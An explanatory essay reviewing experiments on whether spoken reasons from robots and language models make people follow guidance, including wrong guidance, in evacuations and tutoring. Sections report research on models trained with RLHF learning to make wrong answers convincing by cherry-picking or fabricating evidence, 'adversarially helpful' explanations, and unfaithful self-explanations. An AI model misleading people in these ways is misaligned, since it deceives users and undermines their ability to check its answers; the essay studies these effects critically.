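Unlike a highlighted path, the explanation "The west stairs are too hot" doesn't make the robot's answer easier to check. If it also makes the woman think the robot is less likely to be wrong, checking will seem less worthwhile. The high stakes of a fire should make her more willing to check, as the 50-cent reward did in the mazes, but smoke also makes checking harder, and losing time is more dangerous.

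### How much should a good reason count?

A convincing reason is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with convincing reasons more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing reason | right) / P(convincing reason | wrong)

The odds are the chance that the instruction is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The prior odds apply before the robot gives its reason, and the posterior odds apply after. The fraction is how often right instructions come with convincing reasons, divided by how often wrong instructions do.

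Suppose the woman thinks this kind of guidance is right 80% of the time, so her prior odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. This figure and the other inputs below are invented for illustration.

| Invented example | Human guide | Language-model robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right instructions that come with a convincing reason | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong instructions that come with a convincing reason | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of being right after a convincing reason | 92% | 81% |
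| Chance of being right after an unconvincing reason | 36% | 67% |

For the human guide, the posterior odds after a convincing reason are 4 × 0.9/0.3 = 12, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. For the robot, they are 4 × 0.95/0.90 ≈ 4.2, or about 81%, so its convincing reason should barely raise her confidence from 80%. If she judges the robot as she would judge a person, she will be 92% confident, which is about 11 points too high.

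She will also put the chance that the robot is wrong at 8% when it is really 19%. If checking the other stairs would be a tenth as bad for her as a wrong turn, she should check by the rule above, but she won't because her estimate is too low.

She has lost a warning sign. In this example, 70% of a human guide's wrong instructions come with an unconvincing reason, and hearing one would cut her confidence from 80% to 36%. Only 10% of the robot's wrong instructions come with an unconvincing reason.

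Real data suggest that a language model's reasons are only slightly informative, at least for people who can't check them. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read one-sided explanations accepted right answers about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones. That ratio would raise 80% confidence to about 84%, which is closer to the invented figure for the robot than to the one for the human guide. The comparison is rough because accepting an answer is not the same as finding its explanation convincing.

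It is less clear whether listeners judge a model's reasons as they would a person's. Palod and colleagues cite one study in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models that gave their default explanations, and another in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Both results are consistent with this, but neither study measured how often people expect a wrong answer to come with a good reason. People would also need feedback to correct a mistaken expectation. Jones's students learned almost nothing about which assistant to believe until they saw the correct answers.

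### Why language models can defend wrong answers

A good-sounding reason for a wrong answer persuades partly because of how language models are trained. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a separate model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. When people can't tell whether an answer is right, this process rewards answers that merely sound right.

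In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed a small model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them and more pay for correct judgements. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the researchers trained the model on a more general set of preferences, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

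The evaluators' comments showed that the trained models made wrong answers convincing by picking out favourable evidence, making evidence up, or building consistent arguments on false claims. In terms of Bayes' rule, the training raised P(convincing reason | wrong), though the rise may differ in size for larger models with different training. The time limit probably mattered too, since three minutes is little time to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words.

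A model asked to explain a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) named this "adversarial helpfulness" in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They gave now-old versions of GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT 500 commonsense questions, each with a tempting wrong answer to defend. GPT-4's explanations raised people's ratings of how convincing the wrong answers were from 2.96 to 3.53 on a five-point scale. The other two models' explanations raised the ratings by only 0.06 and 0.10.

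The study's smallest rises in ratings mean little because average ratings of the wrong answers already ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three models before people read any explanation. The prompt also instructed the models to convince the audience that the wrong answer was "definitely correct" and not to admit that other answers were possible, so the results show what the models could do on request, but not how often they would mislead people without such a prompt.

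But a robot's designers could create a similar situation without meaning to deceive anyone. If they have a language model explain choices that a separate planning program makes, the model could generate a good-sounding reason for a wrong choice.

The robot's defence of a wrong answer can also hide the cause of the mistake, such as a bias in its training examples. The woman would be right to hesitate if she knew about that bias, but an unfaithful explanation gives no hint of it.

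Recent work suggests that unfaithful explanations are still a problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports generally favourable results, but it includes an example in which a model chooses whether a car should swerve or drive on towards pedestrians. The model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, which contradicted its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

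An explanation that sounds self-aware doesn't guarantee good judgment either. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six leading models judge authors' ages from their writing, told the models the correct ages, and collected their explanations. The model that relied most on stereotypes used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and often to criticize its own reasoning.

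In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, models had to say what change to a text would alter their decision. One way of prompting them brought their explanations closer to the reasons people would give, but made the explanations less faithful to how the models made their decisions. A designer who judged a robot's explanations by how sensible they sounded might choose such a prompt without noticing that the explanations had become less faithful.

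People make up reasons too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly manipulated. The invented figure of 30% for a human guide may therefore be too low. If so, a person's good reason is also weaker evidence than it seems.

### Reasons that don't suit a robot

A reason that sounds fine from a person can fail when a robot gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed people online a picture of either a person or a small humanoid robot offering them a cookie, sometimes with an offer of two dollars to eat it. In every version, the speaker explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. The analysis covered 292 people.

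On a seven-point scale, people rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 when a person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. Across the experiment, people who found the story less plausible trusted the speaker less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to accept the cookie.

This is a correlation, since the researchers measured how plausible each person found the story but did not vary it. People also rated plausibility after deciding about the cookie, so some who had refused may have given the story a lower rating to justify their choice. Deciding whether to accept a stranger's cookie is also very different from choosing a fire exit. Still, the result suggests that people judge whether a reason makes sense coming from a robot, and don't simply respond to hearing one.

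That does little to protect the woman if the robot's false reason is something a robot could plausibly know. She might doubt a robot that said it had smelled smoke on the west stairs, but she would expect a robot to measure temperature. She may also miss subtler mismatches. In the Eurovision experiment, some explanations mentioned a singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants Spillner and colleagues questioned pointed this out.

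## Do people follow an evacuation robot more when it gives a reason?

In the closest existing test, adding a relevant reason to a robot's request raised the share of people who followed it from 22% to 44%. But the evacuation was simulated online, and the robot's exit was no worse than the alternative. When researchers have set off alarms in real buildings, nearly everyone has followed the robot without hearing a reason, so there was little room for a reason to increase that share.

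### Robots that only point

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known physical experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know there would be an emergency. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. There they filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

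While the conference room door was closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was in the other direction and was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. It had led 13 of them straight to the conference room, but had taken the other 13 into the wrong room first and driven in circles. With only 26 people, the true rate could be as low as about 87%, which is still very high given that half of them had just seen the robot get lost.

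Five more people followed the robot after seeing it break down, according to Computerworld. In another trial, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture in the way. Two went where it pointed and two stayed beside it, so at most two left the way they had come in.

Except in the case of the dark room, following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and the way back led through smoke. Researchers nevertheless often cite the experiment as evidence of overtrust. In the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner adds that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. So most weren't knowingly choosing the robot over the sign, and some may have followed it because it seemed to be part of the study.

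Robinette's team also asked people afterwards whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it, and *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) argues that this question may have suggested the answer. The 26 people did comply, but their reasons are less clear.

A larger set of physical experiments had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning for 112 people, some alone and some in groups, at various stages of the project. Overall, 95.28% followed the robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit.

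The same team describes the procedure in more detail in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023). The robot led each person to a room to read a paper. Four minutes later the alarm sounded, and the robot waved its arms towards the door and set off for the exit, with an operator driving it by remote control. The researchers mention gestures but no spoken reasons. Of the 14 people who each had a single robot to themselves, 12 followed it. Both exits had exit signs, so following the robot was again not an obvious mistake.

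Robinette's team suspected that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner, a member of both teams, suggested that people overestimate what robots know about the world. If either is right, people already have a reason to follow the robot when it points, and a spoken reason may be redundant.

### How much room is left for a reason

If 95% of people follow a robot that only points, giving a reason can raise that share by at most 5 points. An experiment would need nearly 600 people in each group, about five times as many as took part in all the Penn State experiments together, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 98%. It would need only about 70 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 44%. A physical experiment that found no effect from giving a reason could therefore have missed a real one.

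People don't always follow robots in such large numbers. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's study in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. In simulations, far fewer people follow the robot when a crowd runs the other way.

For *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people online to move through a simulated office. A robot that never spoke led them to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure eight around an office. Then an emergency began, and a timer counted down from 40 seconds. The robot gestured towards an exit on the right, and for half of the participants a crowd of animated people ran to the left. The table gives the results for a robot that led people towards the exit.

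| Share who followed the simulated robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had made no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot had made a mistake | 60% | 11.9% |

When the robot had made a mistake and there was a crowd, 78% of people followed the crowd. Even fewer people, about 2% or 3%, followed the robots when there was a crowd and the robots stood still and pointed people on to the next robot. Going with the crowd can be sensible, since a crowd moving left is some evidence of an exit there.

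After an earlier mistake, the simulated robot lost 15 points without a crowd and 33 points with one, but a mistake made no difference for the real robot in the smoke. In another simulation, reported trust fell by 53% after a robot guided people badly through a maze (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). Simulation results may not hold in a real building, possibly because people at a computer have more attention to spare for judging the robot than people facing smoke.

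A reason can most affect what people do when they have grounds to doubt the robot, such as a crowd, an earlier mistake or a dark room full of furniture. The robot is also more likely to be wrong in those situations, so giving reasons could do harm there even if it made no difference in most evacuations.

The woman in the corridor can see neither stairwell, so if she were alone, she would probably go east even if the robot gave no reason. The reason might matter much more if she saw her colleagues hurrying west. "The west stairs are too hot" would give her grounds to think they were making a mistake.

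### One request with four endings

The closest test of such a reason is *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020). It used the situation in which the fewest people had followed the leading robot. Each of 240 online participants followed the robot through its figure eight to the meeting room. When the emergency began, the crowd ran left and the robot pointed right.

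This time the robot also had a message, which always began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". The researchers modelled the endings on the copying-machine requests in Langer's 1978 experiment and assigned 60 people to each ending. They compared these groups with the no-message group from the 2019 experiment.

| How the request ended | Type of message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No message at all | Gestures only | 11.9% |
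| No added words | Bare request | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot?" | Placebic explanation | 25.0% |
| "because I am an emergency robot?" | Claim to authority | 31.7% |
| "because I know the closest exit?" | Relevant reason | 44.1% |

When the robot gave the relevant reason, people split almost evenly between following it and following the crowd, even though it had just led them in a figure eight.

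The bare request and the request with the relevant reason differ only in the reason, so they make the most useful comparison. The gap between them is 22 points and is statistically significant (p = .018). Each group had only 59 people after exclusions, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 6 to 39 points.

The "emergency robot" and "closest exit" messages made a significant difference compared with no message, but the bare request and the placebic explanation did not. No other difference between groups was significant, including the one between the placebic explanation and the relevant reason.

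Five groups make ten possible pairs, and the more pairs researchers test, the more likely they are to find a significant difference by chance. After a strict correction for this, only the difference between no message and "closest exit" would remain significant. But the team had predicted that more people would follow the robot when its message was more informative. A single test for a rise in following across the four messages, in the order the team had set, gives a p-value of about .007. The rise is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

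The evidence that uninformative reasons work is much weaker. When the robot gave the reason "because I am a robot", 15 of 60 people followed it, compared with 13 of 59 for the bare request. Nayyar and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations increase following "even if these messages are uninformative", but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the effect of uninformative messages was not significant. The content of the message seems to have mattered more than the word "because".

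Claiming authority may help a real robot less than the table suggests. The robot in the 2016 experiment already had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so it didn't need to state its authority.

### A longer explanation

A language model can easily turn a short reason into a paragraph. Nayyar's team tested something similar in a second experiment with 120 new participants. One group received a short message almost identical to the "closest exit" message. It persuaded 42.4% of them, close to the 44.1% in the first experiment, which makes the earlier figure more credible.

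The other group received a long message saying that there was an emergency in another part of the building and that the robot knew where. It also said that the robot had learned all the exits and could use its camera to "figure out the closest unblocked exit". A language-model robot might give much the same explanation if its prompt contained a floor plan and a description of its sensors.

The long message persuaded 38.6% of people, so the extra detail had no detectable benefit. People who received it also took 7.47 seconds longer to evacuate, a substantial delay when the 2019 version of the simulation allowed only 40 seconds. The team reports strong evidence for the delay (p = .004), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .05, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

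Nayyar's team notes that human emergency staff train to avoid conversation during an evacuation. Wagner hopes that explanations can help prevent overtrust, but advises designers not to let evacuation robots hold question-and-answer sessions or explain at length. A good explanation may delay people even when the robot is sending them the right way.

### Was anyone misled?

In these two experiments, the left and right exits were equally far away and the simulation put no danger at either, so people who followed the robot did not choose a worse exit. The results therefore measure compliance, but not overreliance on wrong guidance. They also can't show whether people can tell good guidance from bad, because the robot's guidance was never better or worse than the crowd's.

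The reason was misleading, however, because the robot claimed to know the closest exit but recommended one that was no closer than the other. Participants could not see either exit without moving a long way, so they could not quickly check the claim. More people thus followed a harmless instruction when the robot gave an unsupported reason. More might also follow a dangerous instruction if the danger were equally hard to see, but the experiment did not test this.

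The control group came from the 2019 experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive a message or no message, and the people recruited in 2019 may have differed from those recruited later. This makes the rise from 11.9% less reliable. It does not affect the rise from 22.0% to 44.1%, because both of those groups were in the new experiment.

"Would you like to follow me?" is also a polite question that people can easily refuse, whereas the robot in the corridor gives an order. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority because he expects more people to comply. If more people followed a firm order than the polite request, there would be fewer people left for a reason to persuade.

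Participants' own accounts also don't establish whether the messages made them trust the robot. Across the groups in the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but fewer than a third ended up in the corridor leading to its exit. Only 38% believed the robot would find an exit quickly. Some people may have started following the robot and then changed their minds, which Wagner notes can be seen in recordings of participants' movements.

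The researchers also never state whether people read or heard the robot's messages. They describe the robot as displaying messages, which suggests text on the screen. A real alarm could make a spoken reason hard to hear, which is partly why Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2014) concentrated on visual signals in *Assessment of robot guidance modalities conveying instructions to humans in emergency situations*.

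A robot in the building could also influence people through its manner. *A Matter of Height* (2025) cites a 2012 study in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's evacuation requests when it showed nervousness and fear.

The researchers wrote all the messages themselves, whereas a robot using a language model could adapt its reason to the situation. For example, it might tell someone who hesitated that the crowd was running towards a locked door. This experiment does not show how much more persuasive that would be.

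### "This exit is closer"

An earlier simulation also found that a short, relevant claim could persuade people. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) studied how a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake. As in the later experiments, a robot led people to a meeting room and then offered to guide them out in an emergency. There was no crowd, but a marked exit was nearby.

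When the robot displayed no message, 71% of people followed it if it had taken them directly to the meeting room, and 24% followed it if it had taken a roundabout route. Significantly more people followed the roundabout robot in another group, where it displayed "This exit is closer" in a speech bubble during the emergency. An empty speech bubble made no significant difference, so the message did more than draw attention to the robot.

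The claim was again unsupported, because the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants accepted the claim without trying to check it. They had 30 seconds to get out, which left little time to check, and they again lost little by believing the robot.

People also followed the roundabout robot significantly more often if, during the emergency, it apologised for taking so long or promised "to be a better guide this time", though neither message contains information about the exits. An apology or promise made immediately after the mistake, before the emergency, had no significant effect. Some of the benefit of "This exit is closer" may therefore have come from the robot responding to people's doubts at the right moment.

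The analysis may also exaggerate the effect of the messages. The researchers excluded 131 people who could not correctly identify what the robot had told them, but people in the two main control groups had no message to identify, so this check did not remove inattentive people from those groups. Participants who remembered a message had probably paid closer attention to the robot and may have been more willing to follow it anyway.

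Wagner lists another message from the same line of research, "The other exit is blocked". This is closer to the robot's claim about the west stairs than "I know the closest exit" is, because it gives people a reason to reject the alternative. He also reports that messages failed to restore trust when they appeared too briefly, and concludes that people have to consider a message consciously for it to work. This is further evidence that people don't respond automatically to anything that sounds like a reason.

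### From simulations to buildings

Nayyar's team planned to follow its 2020 simulation with physical experiments that summer, but postponed them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The physical experiments it published in 2023 compared different ways of guiding people, and individuals with groups. They did not compare a robot that gave reasons with one that gave none.

In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) list the variations they planned next. The robot would change direction partway, lead people through a closed door, or tell them to shelter where they were. In another variation, actors would ignore the robot's directions, which would give participants some cause to doubt it. None of these variations would test whether people follow the robot more when it gives a reason.

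Other recent work varies the robot's body or movements. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (2023), Hu, Ryu and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare a robot that kept moving towards the exit with one that waited until people were ready to leave. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment in which participants witness a shooting and a robot gives them a series of bad recommendations. The robot finally tries to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one close to the shooter.

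Following Holbrook's robot would clearly be a mistake, so the experiment measures overreliance better than one with two equally good exits would. Participants also see other people escape through the nearby exits, which should make some of them hesitate to follow the robot. But the groups differ in whether the robot looks human or gives guidance at all, not in the reasons it offers.

Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people what they thought would persuade them. In one study, people watched a video of a robot announcing that a fire alarm was not a drill and asking them to follow it to the assembly point. When the robot had a partly human form and gave no further explanation, 93% said they would comply, compared with 79% when it was a small box on wheels. These are stated intentions, but they are again so high that a reason could raise them only a little.

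In another study, 50 people ranked ways of making the fire instruction more convincing. Twelve gave first place to simply repeating the instruction, more than chose any single addition, such as a safety statistic or background information about the assembly point. But most ranked one of the five additions first, and an assurance that the assembly point was safe had the best average rank, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an instruction without reasons. The message people rank highest on a questionnaire also may not be the one they are most likely to follow in a fire.

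Nayyar and colleagues predicted that placebic explanations might have more influence in a real evacuation, when people are under stress. To test this physically, researchers would have to give people a reason not to follow the robot, as the simulation did with the crowd and the robot's earlier mistake.

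## Do people give in when a robot in the room argues for a wrong answer?

People often give in if they aren't sure of the answer themselves. In the most detailed experiment, students abandoned a right answer in about three quarters of the disagreements in which a robot argued for the wrong one. Schoolchildren doing sums they knew well gave in much less often. No experiment described here compared a robot that argued for a wrong answer with one that gave the same answer without reasons, so the results don't show how much the robot's arguments influenced people.

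### Eight questions about circuits

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) tested 40 Swedish high-school students with an average age of almost 18. Each student sat alone with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated human face, and a screen that showed a statement about an electric circuit. The student first chose "true" or "false" on the screen. The robot then asked what the student had chosen, said whether it agreed, and gave four spoken arguments for its own answer. The student then chose again and moved on to the next question without being told who had been right.

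The robot ran without a human operator. The researchers wrote its arguments in advance instead of using a language model, so that they could control when it was wrong. It argued for the right answer on six questions and the wrong answer on two.

The robot's two wrong arguments were at least somewhat plausible. One began with a true statement, that two bulbs connected in parallel have a lower combined resistance than either bulb alone. The robot then claimed that more current would therefore flow through that pair than through a third bulb. But in its own later argument, the robot treated the pair and the third bulb as connected in series, where the current through both must be the same. A student who remembered that rule could catch the error, but would have to do it while listening to the robot.

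Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases (84%). The rate for each kind of question can be calculated from the number of times students kept their own answer.

| Questions | Robot's answer | Disagreements | Students switched | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rated easy | Wrong | 45 | 34 | 76% |
| Four rated medium | Right | 55 | 46 | 84% |
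| Two rated difficult | Right | 39 | 37 | 95% |

On the two questions the robot got wrong, the share of right answers fell from 56% before it argued to 14% afterwards. On the six it got right, the share rose from 61% to 95%. Listening to the robot raised the students' average score over all eight questions from 60% to 75%, which is also what a student would have scored by adopting its answer every time.

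The students gave in almost as often when the robot was wrong as when it was right, switching in 76% of disagreements compared with 88%. The gap was about 13 points, and the researchers found no significant effect of the robot being wrong after they allowed for difficulty and ability. In the online experiment by Jones and colleagues, where a language model argued in conversation, the gap was 33 points.

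The paper's conclusion describes the result more strongly, with 30 of the 40 students going along with the robot's wrong answer on both questions. That count includes students who had picked the wrong answer before the robot gave its view. The robot didn't cause those errors, but it may have kept the students from correcting them, since in all 35 of these cases the student heard four faulty arguments for the answer and stuck with it.

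### How much did the students know?

González-Oliveras and colleagues deliberately had the robot argue for wrong answers to two questions that students had found easy on a circuits test their teachers gave them a month earlier. If the students knew the right answers, the robot talked people out of things they knew, which would be alarming.

In the experiment, though, the questions don't look easy. Students' first answers to them were right 56% of the time, compared with 66% for the four questions rated medium, and guessing on a true-or-false question gives 50%. If we assume that students either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in only about 10 of the 80 cases. They kept their answers despite the robot's argument in 11. The results are therefore consistent with nearly everyone who knew the answer keeping it and nearly everyone who was guessing giving in.

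That model is too simple, because wrong answers can come from misunderstanding as well as guessing. If some did, more of the right answers would reflect knowledge. But the students' own reports also suggest that they were often unsure. On a five-point scale, they rated their certainty before the robot convinced them at an average of 2.97, near the midpoint. Jones's students, by contrast, were 95% confident in the right answers that a language model argued against, and 42% of them gave up those answers. The 76% and the 42% measure different things, so the higher figure isn't evidence that a robot is more persuasive than a chat window.

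Some students may have followed the robot without quite believing it. Looking back, they more often named the questions it got wrong as places where it was less convincing than as places where it was more convincing, and the reverse was true for the questions it got right. They could have formed these doubts later, when the questionnaire prompted them, but if they had them at the time, the doubts seldom stopped them from switching.

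### A certain robot and an uncertain one

On the four medium questions, the robot varied how sure it seemed. To seem certain, it used phrases like "I'm convinced that it's true", spoke 10% faster than normal, and looked straight at the student with wide eyes. To seem uncertain, it used phrases like "I'm a little unsure", spoke 10% slower, paused, and tilted its head. In a neutral form, it used none of these signals.

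Students switched to the robot's answer in 17 of 18 disagreements with the certain robot (94.4%), 19 of 23 with the neutral one (82.6%) and 10 of 14 with the uncertain one (71.4%). A simple test comparing the certain and uncertain counts would not rule out chance (p ≈ .14), but the researchers' own model, which adjusts for ability and difficulty, shows a clear difference (p = .001). It is plausible that students gave in more often to the certain robot than to the uncertain one, but the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

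The robot meant to seem uncertain didn't come across as very uncertain. In a separate check, 59 people watched clips of it and rated its certainty at 2.86 on a scale where 1 is highly uncertain and 4 is neutral. A robot that expressed serious doubt might persuade fewer people than this one did.

More importantly for safety, the robot was right on all four of these questions, so its uncertainty made students more likely to reject good advice. It always sounded neutral on the two questions where it was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a hesitant robot would have prevented mistakes. Whether it had sounded certain or uncertain on the preceding questions made no significant difference on those two.

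### Who gave in

On the two questions where the robot was wrong, students who used language models more than average switched to its answer 71% more often than lighter users did (a relative difference, p = .038). On the questions where the robot was right, the difference was 26% and not significant. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that experience with AI makes its answers seem more reliable, even when no language model is involved, as in this study.

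This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers tested about two dozen questionnaire items, so one or two would probably look significant on the wrong questions by chance alone. Three did, this one and two others, which showed that reserved students and quiet students gave in less. The researchers also didn't assign students to use language models, so heavier users may have differed in other ways, such as how much they liked talking to machines.

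An earlier study by the same group found a similar pattern, though González-Oliveras and colleagues describe it only briefly, as an exploratory study they had submitted for publication. A robot argued for an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and a large majority of students conformed. Students with positive attitudes to robots and more experience of language models were more likely to conform, while those who took pride in being good at maths resisted more. The description gives no numbers, so it supports the pattern but doesn't show how strong it is. The circuit study grew out of this earlier one, so the researchers at least expected to find the link with language models.

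A student's first response also predicted the later ones. The 32 students who switched at their first disagreement switched in 94% of later disagreements, on average, compared with 58% for the seven who first refused. The researchers suggest that refusing once may build confidence. It is equally possible that some students are stubborn from the start.

### What the arguments added

The arguments may have caused only some of the 34 switches. The robot announced its answer before it argued, and some students may have changed their minds as soon as it disagreed, but they couldn't record a new answer until they had heard all four arguments. In Danry's online experiment, verdicts without explanations accounted for most of the effect, and a verdict might be harder to ignore when it comes from a robot facing you across the table.

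The stakes were also low, because a student who is wrong about a light bulb loses nothing by trusting the robot, and changing an answer takes one click. The woman in the corridor would have more reason to question the robot, but she has had no training on the stairwells comparable to the students' study of circuits.

### Robots that speak through a language model

Experiments with scripted arguments don't show whether a robot would be as persuasive if a language model chose its words, and few studies measure this. In their review of 86 studies of robots with language models, Wang and colleagues call the research largely exploratory, with very different set-ups and measures. The studies tend to evaluate how well the robot does its task and how people feel about it, but neither measure shows how often people follow the robot when it is wrong. The initial search was in July 2025, so the review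 would miss newer experiments.

Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, write that no earlier work on such robots had looked at whether people change a decision to follow the robot's suggestion. They ran a pilot with 12 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot connected to GPT-4 Turbo. Each person divided 100 Swiss francs among invented charities, 20 school lessons among subjects, and 400 grams of food among ingredients. The robot then argued for whichever option had received the least, and the person could question it before deciding again.

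People complied with the robot in 22 of 36 attempts (61%): 9 of 12 on food, 7 of 12 on lessons and 6 of 12 on charities. The robot gave reasons in almost every attempt, but they were usually short, and it explained at length only when someone asked. It also asked for very little, such as moving 10 of the 100 francs.

One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said afterwards that it was not persuasive at all. This is a good reason to record what people do as well as what they think of the robot. The pilot measures compliance but can't measure overreliance, because there is no correct way to divide money among invented charities.

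The pilot also shows why researchers like to script what a robot says. The model had instructions to keep trying to persuade people. In one conversation it carried on after two clear refusals, but in two others it didn't press its case even when the participant asked for its opinion. If a robot argues much harder with some people than with others, an experimenter can't easily tell what caused the difference in compliance.

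One response is to control the information a system has instead of its output. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a "knowledge-based persuasion model", in which a system's information about itself, the user and the situation shapes how it tries to persuade, and that shapes how the user responds. In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, food and investment decisions with a GPT-4 chat agent. People followed its recommendations more when it had information about them or about the decision. Giving it a more assertive, outgoing personality made no significant difference.

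This test used an online chat with no robot, but it suggests that a guidance robot would become more persuasive if its designers gave it a detailed description of the building. The added detail also made the advice more accurate, and agents without it sometimes made things up. A robot using last year's floor plan could still give persuasive details, but they might be wrong.

### Language-model robots that give wrong answers

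*Robot Tutors or Peers?* (Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues, 2026) records what pupils did after a language-model robot gave them wrong advice. In the experiment, 54 Tanzanian primary-school pupils, with an average age of almost 13, worked through maths questions with a NAO, a small humanoid robot that spoke Swahili using GPT-4. The robot introduced itself to half of them as a teacher and to the other half as a friend who was also learning.

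The pupils did five hard exam questions with help from the robot, which had the correct solutions. They also did four very easy sums, and the robot disagreed with whatever they answered. If the pupil said that 8 + 2 is 10, the robot said it was 16, "because if we have two eights, we add them together". The pupil could discuss the sum with the robot for a few rounds before giving a final answer.

Thirteen of the 54 pupils (24%) changed at least one right answer to a wrong one. In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 had answered four similar sums correctly, so most knew how to do these. The robots talked pupils out of 26 right answers in total, roughly one in eight.

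That is far below the 76% in the circuit study. The two groups differ in age, country, school subject and robot, so many things could explain the gap. The most obvious explanation is that a 13-year-old knows what 8 + 2 is and the robot's reason for 16 is very weak, so it is surprising that anyone gave in.

When the researchers asked why, the pupils said the robot had been so good on the hard questions that they assumed it must be right again. One pupil had noticed that the robot teacher praised right answers and corrected wrong ones, and so took the correction as proof of a mistake. These comments suggest that the 13 pupils were responding to the robot's record at least as much as to its reasons. Jones's students similarly gave up near-certain answers most often to an assistant that had been right four times in a row.

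Rutatola and colleagues conclude that the friend was more persuasive than the teacher, because 93% of the changed answers in the friend's group went from right to wrong, against 57% in the teacher's. But those are shares of changed answers, and the teacher's group also made more changes from wrong to right. Seven pupils in the friend's group changed 14 right answers to wrong ones, and six pupils in the teacher's group changed 12, which shows no sign of a difference. Most pupils thought the friend was a teacher anyway.

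Many of the pupils who didn't give in to the robot thought it was testing them. "I knew it was a test," one said. People in a burning building are unlikely to think a robot is testing them, so they may give in more often than the pupils did in the classroom.

Children may give in to a robot even when it offers no reason. Discover Magazine's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* describes an experiment in which children deferred to robots about which lines were longer or shorter. So some of the Tanzanian pupils might have accepted "16" without hearing about the two eights.

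### Children who caught the mistakes

Another classroom study is more encouraging. For *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a Pepper robot to an English primary school in 2023. The robot read out answers and explanations that GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, had generated for 29 maths questions. The model had made mistakes in 13 of them, sometimes in the answer and sometimes only in the explanation, so the researchers didn't have to plant any errors.

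The 77 pupils, aged roughly 7 to 11, wrote down their own answer to each question, heard the robot's, and then rated whether the robot was right. They identified the robot's wrong answers as wrong 72% of the time, rising to 81% when their own answer had been right. They identified its right answers as right 76.5% of the time. By this measure, the children could tell right answers from wrong ones quite well, and better when they could do the sum themselves.

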